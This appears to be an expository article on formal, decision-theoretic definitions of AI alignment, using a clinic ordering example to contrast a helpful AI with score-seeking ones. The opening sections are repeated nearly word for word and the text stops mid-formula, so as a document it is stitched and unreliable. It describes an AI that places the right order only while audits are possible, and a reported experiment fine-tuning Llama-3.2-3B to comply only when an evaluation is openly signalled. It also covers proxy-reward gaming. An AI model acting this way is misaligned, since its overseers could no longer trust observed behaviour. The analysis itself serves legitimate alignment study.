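# Formal definitions of AI alignment in decision-theoretic and causal models

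## What would a formal definition of alignment have to capture?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what some person or group wants. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Alignment researchers use the same terms, usually with an AI as the agent. Most definitions of alignment are a sentence or two of ordinary English, but a smaller body of work tries to define it mathematically, using decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty), the economics of contracts, and models of cause and effect. An exact definition might let researchers prove that a training method produces aligned systems, or measure how far a particular system falls short.

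In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He had in mind something like a human assistant who is doing their best but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. If H prefers oranges, and the assistant buys apples in the belief that H likes apples, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned. Knowing more about H would help the assistant buy the right fruit but would not make it more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property intent alignment. His stereotypical example of the opposite was an AI that wants a future with a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

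A drawback of Christiano's narrow definition is that an AI still counts as aligned if it tries its hardest but misreads people's values or builds a second AI that turns out to be unaligned.

Christiano also admitted that both halves of the definition were extremely imprecise. He thought it would be a mistake, for example, to say that a system is "trying" to maximise whatever its developers trained it to maximise, since natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness and hardly anyone goes through the day trying to maximise that. Three years later, in *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) still knew of no way to express an AI's intent mathematically. They added that asking the system would not help, because one would not know whether to trust the answer.

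Christiano considered "what H wants" even more of a problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things the phrase could mean, including what H instructs, what H intends and what would be good for H. If a clinic manager tells an AI to repeat last winter's order, the literal instruction covers even a product the clinic no longer uses. She presumably intended to have the right stock on the shelves, and what would be good for her may be something she has not thought of.

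### Utilities, probabilities and policies

A utility function is the usual mathematical representation of what H wants. It gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes H prefers. These numbers alone don't determine what H should do, because people rarely know which outcome an act will bring, so expected utility theory adds probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the theory with an umbrella. A walker can take the umbrella or leave it at home, and it will either rain or not. Say the chance of rain is 0.6. She gives a utility of 5 to staying dry but encumbered, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with her hands free. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it could lead to, each weighted by its probability:

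$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if she performs act $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Taking the umbrella gives her a utility of 5 for certain. Leaving it gives her an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, she would rank the outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to predict or guide a choice under uncertainty, because the spacing between the utilities also matters. (Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the choice.) If she kept the original utilities but the chance of rain fell to 0.4, leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 6, and she should leave it even though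 she wants the same things as before. Changes in probability like this one cause a good deal of trouble for definitions of alignment.

Whether a utility function describes anything inside the chooser is a separate question. Decision theorists today mostly read utility as a measure of preference, and economists sometimes use the theory to predict choices without assuming that it describes the mental process behind them. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) similarly counts anything as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, so a walking robot often qualifies and a rock rarely does. This is convenient for modelling, but it means that someone who ascribes a utility function to an AI may not have said anything about its motives.

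An AI that acts repeatedly also has a policy, a rule for what it does in each situation it can observe. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) writes this as $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ given the history $h$ of the interaction and any further information $z$ it has at that moment. The subscript $\theta$ stands for whatever produces the behaviour, such as a set of objectives or rules.

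### Handing the decision to someone else

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) is a classic economic account of delegation, in which one or more principals engage an agent to perform a service and give the agent some authority to decide. Jensen and Meckling argued that if both sides maximise their own utility, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. To reduce this problem, the principal can offer incentives and pay for monitoring, and the agent can put up guarantees. Even so, the agent's decisions usually still differ from those that would be best for the principal, and Jensen and Meckling called the money value of this difference the residual loss.

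*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) treats AI alignment as a principal-agent problem, a kind of problem common in everyday life. A car owner wants only the necessary repairs, but the mechanic may earn more by doing others. A grocer filling an online order would like to get rid of whatever is about to expire. In both cases, the agent's interests differ from the principal's, and the agent has information that the principal lacks. LaCroix thinks the hidden information matters at least as much as the conflict of interest. If nothing were hidden, the principal could write a contract that controlled the agent completely, however much their aims conflicted.

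Economists mostly take the agent's goals as given and ask how to reward it. Korinek and Balwit point out that the designer of an AI asks how to give it goals that lead to the outcomes the principal desires. In their scheme, things can go wrong when the principal works out her own goals, when she conveys them to the agent, or when the agent translates them into actions.

### The clinic's winter order

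A clinic manager lets an AI choose among three possible winter orders. Order A is worth 6 to her in any flu season, B is worth 10 in a bad season and nothing in a mild one, and C is worth 2 in either. She puts the chance of a bad season at 0.3, and the AI puts it at 0.8. The supplier, for its own reasons, gives each order a score.

| Order | Worth to the manager, bad season | Worth to the manager, mild season | Supplier score | Who would choose it |
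|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | the manager; the deterred score-seeker |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | the helper |
| C | 2 | 2 | 9 | the score-seeker |

On her own utilities and her own forecast, the manager would order A. What she gets depends on which AI she has.

The helper values outcomes exactly as she does. Since it thinks a bad season likely, it orders B.

The score-seeker's only objective is the supplier score, so it orders C. A clinic could end up with such a system if its developers trained it on the score as a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the manager wants.

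The deterred score-seeker has the same aim, but the clinic may audit the order, and on account of the audit it orders A.

### Agents that act alike

Of the three AIs, only the deterred score-seeker places the order the manager prefers, and it doesn't care about her clinic. Christiano's sentence doesn't make clear whether this AI is aligned. One could say it is trying to do what the manager wants, as a contractor who only wants the fee tries to do what the customer wants. One could equally say it is trying to get a high score, and that A is its best option while someone may be checking.

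A formal definition ought to be clearer than that. One test, the motive question, is whether it distinguishes agents that act alike for different reasons. For example, a helper that shared the manager's forecast would order A, just as the deterred score-seeker does, and the test is whether the definition treats the two differently.

Under a behavioural definition of alignment, two agents with the same policy are either both aligned or both not aligned. A motivational definition depends on what the agent is trying to achieve, so two agents can act alike even though only one is aligned.

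## What would a formal definition of alignment have to capture?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what some person or group wants from it. Economists call the party that hands over a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Alignment researchers use the same terms, usually with an AI as the agent. Most definitions of alignment are a sentence or two of ordinary English. A smaller body of work tries to define it mathematically, using decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty), the economics of contracts, and models of cause and effect. With an exact definition, a researcher could hope to prove that a training method produces aligned systems, or to measure how far a particular system falls short.

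In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He had in mind something like a human assistant who is doing their best but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. If H prefers oranges but the assistant buys apples, believing H likes apples, the assistant still counts as aligned. Knowing more about H would help the assistant buy the right fruit but would not make it more aligned. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property intent alignment and described its stereotypical opposite as an AI that wants a future with a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

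A definition this narrow leaves out some failures. An AI that tries its hardest is still aligned in Christiano's sense even if it misreads people's values or builds a second AI that turns out to be unaligned.

Christiano also admitted that both halves of the definition were extremely imprecise. He thought it would be a mistake to define "trying" as maximising whatever the developers trained the system to maximise, because natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet hardly anyone tries to maximise that. Three years later, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Alignment of Language Agents* that they still knew of no way to express an AI's intent mathematically. They added that asking the system would not help, because one would not know whether to trust the answer.

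Christiano considered "what H wants" even more of a problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separated several things the phrase could mean, including what H instructs, what H intends and what would be good for H. Suppose a clinic manager tells an AI to repeat last winter's order. Her literal instruction covers even a product that nobody at the clinic uses any more. She presumably intended to have the right stock, and what would be good for her may be something she has not thought of.

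### Utilities, probabilities and policies

Mathematical models usually represent what H wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes H prefers. These numbers alone are not enough for H to choose an act, because people rarely know which outcome an act will bring. Expected utility theory therefore adds probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the theory with an umbrella. A walker can take the umbrella or leave it at home, and it will either rain or not. Say the chance of rain is 0.6. She gives a utility of 5 to staying dry but encumbered, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with her hands free. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it could lead to, each weighted by its probability:

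$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if she performs act $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Taking the umbrella gives her a utility of 5 for certain. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, she would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to guide a choice under uncertainty; the spacing between the utilities matters too. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference. If she has the original utilities but the chance of rain falls to 0.4, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 6, and she should leave it, although her preferences are the same. Whether an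 act is right for her can thus depend on a forecast, which causes a good deal of trouble for definitions of alignment.

A utility function that represents an agent's preferences may not describe anything inside the agent. Decision theorists today mostly read utility as a measure of preference, and economists sometimes use the theory to predict choices without supposing that it describes the mental process behind them. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) similarly counts anything as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, so a walking robot often qualifies and a rock hardly ever does. This is convenient for modelling, but it means that someone who ascribes a utility function to an AI may not yet have said anything about its motives.

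An AI that acts repeatedly also has a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in each situation it can observe. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) writes this as $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ given the interaction history $h$ and any further information $z$ it has at that moment. The subscript $\theta$ stands for whatever underlies the behaviour, such as a set of objectives or rules.

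### Handing the decision to someone else

Delegation adds a second decision-maker. In a classic economic account, Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), one or more principals engage an agent to perform some service and give the agent some authority to decide. Jensen and Meckling argued that if both sides maximise their own utility, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. The principal can offer incentives and pay for monitoring, and the agent can put up guarantees, but the agent's decisions will usually still differ from those that would be best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling called the money value of this difference the residual loss.

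LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, treats AI alignment as a principal-agent problem, like those found in everyday life. A car owner wants only the necessary repairs, but the mechanic may earn more by doing others. A grocer filling an online order would like to get rid of whatever is about to expire. In both cases, the agent's interests differ from those of the customer, who is the principal, and the agent knows things the customer does not. LaCroix puts more weight on the difference in knowledge, because if nothing were hidden, the principal could write a contract that controlled the agent completely, however much their aims conflicted.

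Economists mostly take the agent's goals as given and ask how to reward it. Korinek and Balwit point out that the designer of an AI asks how to give it goals that lead to outcomes the principal desires. In their scheme, alignment can fail when the principal works out her own goals, when she conveys them to the agent, or when the agent translates them into actions.

### The clinic's winter order

A clinic manager lets an AI choose one of three possible winter orders. Order A is worth 6 to her in any season, B is worth 10 in a bad flu season and nothing in a mild one, and C is worth 2 in either. She puts the chance of a bad season at 0.3, and the AI puts it at 0.8. The supplier also scores each order, for its own reasons.

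| Order | Worth to the manager, bad season | Worth to the manager, mild season | Supplier score | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | the manager; the deterred score-seeker |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | the helper |
| C | 2 | 2 | 9 | the score-seeker |

On her own utilities and her own forecast, the manager would order A. What she gets depends on which AI she has.

The helper values outcomes exactly as she does. Since it thinks a bad season likely, it orders B.

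The score-seeker optimizes only for the supplier score, so it orders C. A clinic could end up with such a system if its developers trained it on the score as a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the manager wants.

The deterred score-seeker has the same aim, but the clinic may audit the order, and on account of the audit it orders A.

### Agents that act alike

The only AI that places the manager's preferred order does not care about her clinic, and Christiano's sentence does not make clear whether that AI is aligned. One could say that the deterred score-seeker is trying to do what the manager wants, just as a contractor who works only for the fee tries to do what the customer wants. One could equally say that it is trying to get a high score, and that A is the best it can do while someone may be checking.

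A formal definition ought to be clearer than that. One test, the motive question, is whether it distinguishes agents that act alike for different reasons. A helper that shared the manager's forecast would also order A, but the definition should treat it differently from the deterred score-seeker.

A definition of alignment is behavioural if two agents with the same policy must be either both aligned or both not aligned. A motivational definition depends on what the agent is trying to achieve, so two agents can have the same policy and only one be aligned. Much current usage is behavioural. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a misaligned system as one with a propensity for behaviours that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

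There is now a mathematical version too. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, represent what people want as a large family of separate requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss function $\ell$, which scores failures, a distribution $D$ of situations, and a threshold $\tau$ for how much loss is acceptable. The aim is to find a system $h$ that makes the following probability small:

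$$\Pr_{(\ell, D, \tau)\sim T}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big]$$

The score is the probability that the system's average loss exceeds the threshold on a requirement drawn at random from the family $T$. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive roughly as humans do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions when something dangerous happens. Once routine driving meets the threshold, making it smoother doesn't improve the score, so it can't make up for collisions. Because these losses depend only on what the car does, two cars that drive identically get the same score, even if their internal workings differ.

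A behavioural definition is attractive because researchers can apply it to a trained neural network today, and many see no alternative. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a common definition of alignment covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but alignment research in practice deals only with behaviour, because scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, current systems have. One might also argue that the manager wanted a good order and got one, so the reasons behind it should not matter to her.

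She should care because the two agents can act differently in situations that have not come up yet. If the clinic stops its audits, the deterred score-seeker goes back to C, while the helper that shares her forecast keeps ordering A. The boundary is also less sharp than the two labels suggest. Even a behavioural definition can tell the agents apart if the policies it compares cover a winter without audits, but not if an audit is always possible, because then their policies are the same. In practice, testers see only part of a policy. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same signal was only implicit. Because the model was deliberately trained to do this, it shows that such models are possible but not how common they are.

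Korinek and Balwit claim that an agent's goals determine its actions in a given environment, and that one can infer its goals from its actions. The clinic example casts some doubt on this. Nobody could infer from order A whether the agent is pursuing the manager's goals or the supplier score. The helper has exactly the manager's goals but chooses a different action because its forecast differs from hers. The claim may hold if one knows the agent's beliefs and can observe it in enough different situations. Korinek and Balwit do call the perfect translation between goals and actions an idealised benchmark.

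### Mistakes and other aims

Neither the helper nor the score-seeker orders A, so both fail if "aligned" means placing the order that the manager would have placed. But if she showed the helper her evidence for a mild winter, it would have a reason to change its order, whereas no evidence about influenza would change the score-seeker's.

So there is a second test, the mistake question: does the definition separate a mistaken helper from an agent with other aims? ("Mistaken" takes the manager's forecast as the standard, and researchers dispute whose beliefs should count.)

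*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies AI risks partly by this distinction. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, such as by giving confident answers it knows to be wrong. In a mistake, the AI does not realise what its outputs will lead to, as when a system running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Ordinary testing and safety engineering help a great deal against mistakes, but for misalignment the paper also recommends defences that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Kenton and colleagues give a related reason for caring about intent. If an agent is at least trying to do what a person wants, its errors will come from mistakes rather than malice, which might avoid the most damaging behaviour.

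The line is harder to draw than these examples suggest. Shah and colleagues use a very broad notion of knowing, and they count a system as misaligned if training has led it to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and some harmful action is good. By that standard, a helper that knows the manager expects a mild winter, thinks she is wrong, and orders B anyway might well count as misaligned, although it wants everything she wants.

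Researchers disagree about whether a system that fails by mistake is misaligned. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes one conception in which a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. The helper is then misaligned if its forecast is poor. In another conception, which comes from worries about AI systems taking control, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. The helper does not seem to be misaligned in this sense, because it aims at the same effects as the manager. The two conceptions can conflict in practice, since making a model more competent reduces misalignment in the first sense but may make a system with bad aims more dangerous.

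Judging alignment by results can mislead. If the winter is mild, the helper's order is worth 0 and the score-seeker's is worth 2, so the agent that cares only about a supplier's score looks better aligned than the one that shares the manager's values. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more generally that an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. Großmann adds that if people work out the relevant intention only after the event, they can call almost any bad result "unintended", and draws a comparison with negligence law, in which courts judge an act by what was knowable at the time. The formal definitions can meet this objection by fixing the utilities and probabilities before the season starts. They do not meet Großmann's further objection that human values are contested and change over time, since the manager's utilities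 of 6, 10, 0 and 2 are simply assumed.

A motivational definition needs some mathematical object that the helper has and both score-seekers lack. The most obvious candidate is the manager's utility function. The helper has this function by construction, but it still ordered B.

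## Is an agent aligned when its utility function matches its principal's?

The helper's utility function matched the manager's exactly, but an exact match isn't necessary. Suppose another AI doubles each of the manager's utilities and adds five. This changes no choice, as with the walker and her umbrella. At the manager's forecast of 0.3, the AI rates A, B and C at 17, 11 and 9, and the manager rates them at 6, 3 and 2, so both choose A.

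Utility numbers come from preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. If her preferences meet a few conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

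The conditions are these:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries, though she may rate them equal.
- Transitivity: if she likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, she likes p at least as much as r.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if she prefers p to q, she still prefers p when someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

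The proof then constructs the utility function. Her best outcome gets 1 and her worst gets 0. Any other outcome gets the probability p at which she would be indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For the manager, order A gets 0.6, because she likes it as much as a 60% chance of B in a bad season and a 40% chance of B in a mild one.

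The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, and 25 and 5 would have served as well. No other freedom remains. If $u$ and $v$ both represent the same preferences over lotteries, then for every outcome $x$

$$v(x) = \alpha\, u(x) + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. "The agent has the principal's utility function" is therefore best read to mean that the two functions are the same up to such a transformation. The theorem gives no common scale for comparing the agent's utilities with the manager's, so one can't ask whether the agent wants order A more than the manager does.

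### Rewards that rank policies alike

Reinforcement learning uses reward functions, which give the agent a reward at each step. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with each successive step's reward multiplied by a further factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, so that later rewards count for less. In this setting, two reward functions are equivalent when they rank all policies in the same order.

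Doubling every reward obviously keeps the order. A less obvious change, potential shaping, gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and alters the reward for taking action $a$ in $s$ and landing in $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent earns a bonus for entering a situation with high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run all the terms in the middle cancel:

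$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The remainder depends only on the starting situation, which the agent does not choose, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. If the run can end, the final situation needs a potential of zero. A developer could use this to encourage an ordering system to collect supplier quotes, by giving "has quotes" a potential of 5. If the system instead kept the 5 points each time it collected quotes, it might score higher by requesting quotes forever than by ordering anything.

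The condition covers all policies because agreement on only the best one is much weaker. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two different reward functions can have the same optimal policy. An agent that rates A at 6, C at 4 and B at 3 agrees with the manager that A is the best order. But if A sells out, the agent would choose C, while the manager would choose B.

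Whether two reward functions are equivalent can also depend on the environment. For example, one might give the agent 3 for order B, while the other gives 10 for B in a bad season and nothing in a mild one. If the chance of a bad season is 0.3, both give B an expected reward of 3, so they rank policies the same way. At any other chance they assign B different values, and at some they lead the agent to choose different orders.

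### Worley's two statements

In 2018 G Gordon Worley tried to state the alignment problem in this language. He rejected plain equality, $U_A = U_H$, partly because an AI will probably have preferences on matters that leave humans cold, such as details of its own implementation. Instead he proposed, as Statement 1, that agent A is aligned with H over a set of choices $X$ if, for all $x$ and $y$ in $X$,

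$$U_H(x) \le U_H(y) \;\Rightarrow\; U_A(x) \le U_A(y)$$

Statement 2 says the same about bare preference orderings: if H likes $y$ at least as much as $x$, so does A. Worley added it because he doubted that humans are consistent enough to have a utility function. (His Statements 4 and 5 go further and drop the assumption that A and H see the same choices.)

He also explained in words that he wanted A to prefer $x$ to $y$ whenever H does, but that A could prefer either when H has no preference.

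The formula doesn't achieve either of these. An AI that is indifferent to everything has the same $U_A$ for every choice, so $U_A(x) \le U_A(y)$ always holds and the AI counts as aligned with everybody. If H is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, then $U_H(x) \le U_H(y)$ and $U_H(y) \le U_H(x)$ are both true. The formula then requires $U_A(x) \le U_A(y)$ and $U_A(y) \le U_A(x)$, so A must be indifferent as well. That rules out the harmless private preferences that led Worley to drop the equality requirement.

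Both faults go away if one preserves strict preferences instead:

$$U_H(x) < U_H(y) \;\Rightarrow\; U_A(x) < U_A(y)$$

The indifferent AI now fails as soon as H prefers anything to anything, and where H is indifferent the condition is silent.

### Gambles as well as outcomes

As the umbrella example showed, a ranking of outcomes does not determine choices under uncertainty. Even the repaired condition is therefore too weak if $X$ contains only outcomes that are certain. The gambler in the table is an AI that ranks the four outcomes exactly as the manager does.

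| | B, bad season | A | C | B, mild season | Expected utility of B at 0.3 | Order placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | A |
| Rescaled copy | 25 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 11 | A |
| Gambler | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | B |

The gambler orders B on the manager's own forecast, because an expected 3 beats a certain 2. The manager would order B only if the chance of a bad season were above 0.6, while the gambler needs only 0.2. Between those two figures they disagree about whether to order B, although neither is wrong about the flu and they agree about which outcome is better.

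*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2025) presents a system in which one AI questions a stakeholder, writes a weighted list of checkable criteria, and hands the list to other AIs that do the work. The weighted score is a proxy for the stakeholder's true utility. The paper calls a system functionally aligned if the proxy ranks any two outputs the system might produce as the stakeholder would, and claims that optimising such a proxy gives the same optimal policy as optimising the true utility. This is right if a worker AI can choose its output directly, as it more or less can with a written document. It fails once the worker has to choose between a safe option and a gamble, as the clinic's AI does. The paper also measures misalignment as the average squared difference between proxy and true utility, which would penalise the harmless rescaled copy.

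So $X$ should contain lotteries, but the repaired condition is then much stronger than it looked. Suppose the agent and the manager both maximise expected utility, the manager is not indifferent to everything, and the agent preserves all her strict preferences between lotteries. Then the agent's utility function must be a positive affine transformation of hers, which again rules out the private preferences that Worley wanted to allow.

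For example, suppose the agent shares her utilities but adds 0.1 whenever the supplies come in blue boxes, which she doesn't care about. It must choose between order A in white boxes for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of order A in blue boxes and a 1% chance of something worth 0. The agent takes the gamble, because it values the gamble at 0.99 × 6.1, or about 6.04, and the safe order at 6. She values the gamble at only 5.94. A smaller bonus for blue would create the same conflict at a smaller risk. The agent could avoid the conflict by using its preference for blue only to break ties, but its preferences would then violate continuity, and no ordinary utility function could represent them.

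Affine equivalence counts the clinic's helper as aligned and both score-seekers as misaligned, so it passes the motive question and the mistake question. This holds only if the utility function is something the agent pursues. If the function only summarises the agent's choices, and an audit is always possible, then the manager's function summarises the deterred score-seeker's order as well as her own.

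### A copied desire for lunch

An AI with an exact copy of its principal's utility function can still be misaligned if the function refers to whoever holds it. Suppose a hungry manager's utility function ranks "I eat lunch" highly. An AI with the same function wants to eat lunch itself, so if only one sandwich is left, the two compete for it.

The problem is that "I" refers to a different agent in each utility function. The manager's utility function can be written as $u(x, i)$, where $x$ is a complete description of what happens and $i$ is whoever counts as "me". She evaluates outcomes with $u(x, \text{manager})$. An AI given a copy of $u$ would use $u(x, \text{AI})$, but she needs it to use $u(x, \text{manager})$. The test therefore has to compare the two agents' utility functions on the same set of worlds, described with people named, so that "the manager eats" is the same outcome for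 both. Worley's Statement 1 can go wrong here if $X$ lists options such as "have lunch", which the manager and the AI would each read as being about themselves.

The word "now" causes a similar problem. If at noon the AI copies her desire to eat now and keeps it, it will still be trying to feed her at three.

### People who have no utility function

All of this assumes that the principal has a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often do not. In its example, a person chooses between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equal. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to move, but for many people it would not. A utility function cannot represent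 such preferences, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that find such gaps in people's preferences. Li likewise calls completeness an idealisation of actual behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists incommensurable goods as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory as an account of rational preference.

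A traditional defence of complete preferences is that gaps are irrational because someone could exploit them. Suppose she holds an offer to move at the higher salary. She agrees to swap it for staying, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swaps staying for moving at the lower salary, which leaves her worse off than when she started. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that she can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she previously turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent, human or artificial, need not maximise expected utility. That conclusion is still disputed, partly because an agent that can plan ahead might do better by filling in its own gaps.

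Gaps are also a problem for the repaired version of Worley's Statement 2. It lets the agent rank options in any way where the person has no preference, and a gap counts as no preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about an AI like this, which steers people towards the career or form of society it rates best before they have formed a view. The statement would exclude such an AI only if it also required the agent to have a gap wherever the person does.

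If the principal is a group, the freedom to rescale utilities creates a further difficulty. John Harsanyi proved that if every member and the AI satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers whatever all of them prefer, then its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not fix the weights. Suppose a nurse at the clinic rates order A at 2, C at 4 and B at 0. Adding her numbers to the manager's expected utilities gives A 8, C 6 and B 3. Multiplying the nurse's numbers by three doesn't change her preferences, but it puts C ahead of A by 14 to 12. Someone has to decide how much each person counts, because their preferences alone don't determine it.

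### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong thing to match, a deeper objection that would stand even if everyone had a perfect utility function. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and preferences shift with circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones. Expected utility theory covers how to satisfy preferences but hardly addresses which ones a person should have. If someone asks for help in hurting another person out of anger, an agent that matched their preferences of the moment would help, whereas a good assistant might dissuade them or refuse.

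They add an argument about agents that serve someone across many situations. Suppose a developer gives an AI a reward $R(s,c)$ that depends on the situation $s$ and on the context $c$, such as the user's current instruction, and the AI maximises the total over time:

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t)$$

Within each context, the AI may do exactly what the user wants. But it gets more utility in some contexts than in others, so it has an incentive to talk the user into giving instructions that are easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest leaving deliberate gaps in the AI's preferences, so that it doesn't prefer one sequence of contexts to another. They admit that nobody knows how to engineer this at scale.

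They propose that a general-purpose assistant be aligned with the standard of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate. They still accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost and a single scale can represent what they want. The clinic's winter order is probably close to this kind of task.

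Critics of matching disagree about what is wrong with it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods for fine-tuning language models treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Position* (2026) also rejects preference matching, but argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often produce social dysfunction, and that negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. It argues for aligning AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, and proposes a fixed minimum set of commitments that would override many actual preferences.

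The best defence of matching utility functions is that it is an idealised benchmark. Korinek and Balwit call perfect alignment with a whole society a "benchmark". They consider it unattainable and suggest that in practice AI systems can align with a partial ordering of social preferences. Masters and colleagues similarly treat a fully shared utility function as the limiting case in which every agent can see the stakeholder's true utility and optimise it directly.

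This seems a fair answer to the problem of gaps. Where a person's preferences are complete, affine equivalence defines a match exactly, and where they are not, an agent can still respect the strict preferences she has. It is a weaker answer to the objection about targets, because a benchmark is of little use if it measures distance from the wrong target. A defender could replace her preferences with a better standard, such as what she would want if she were well informed, or what a good assistant would do, and keep the mathematics. That works only if the new standard ranks lotteries consistently. One can force almost any standard into this form by assigning utilities to entire histories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that, on such loose terms, even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function.

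## Whose beliefs should an agent use when it pursues the principal's utility?

An agent with exactly the right utility function still needs probabilities to choose, and the clinic's helper uses its own. At its forecast of 0.8, it expects a utility of 8 from order B and 6 from order A. The manager's forecast is 0.3, so she expects only 3 from B. B is the better order only when the forecast is above 0.6, so the helper prefers B and the manager prefers A.

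Under Christiano's definition, the helper is aligned, since it is trying to do what she wants and is at worst mistaken about influenza. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues that an AI can have a person's exact utility function and not be fully aligned with her, because it optimises that function using its own beliefs.

### Intent alignment as a formula

One can write Christiano's sentence as an expected utility calculation. Let $\theta$ be a hypothesis about what the principal wants, and let $U_\theta(a,s)$ be the worth of action $a$ to her if $\theta$ is true and the world is in state $s$. An intent-aligned agent chooses

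$$a^* \in \arg\max_a \sum_{s,\theta} P_A(s,\theta \mid e)\, U_\theta(a,s)$$

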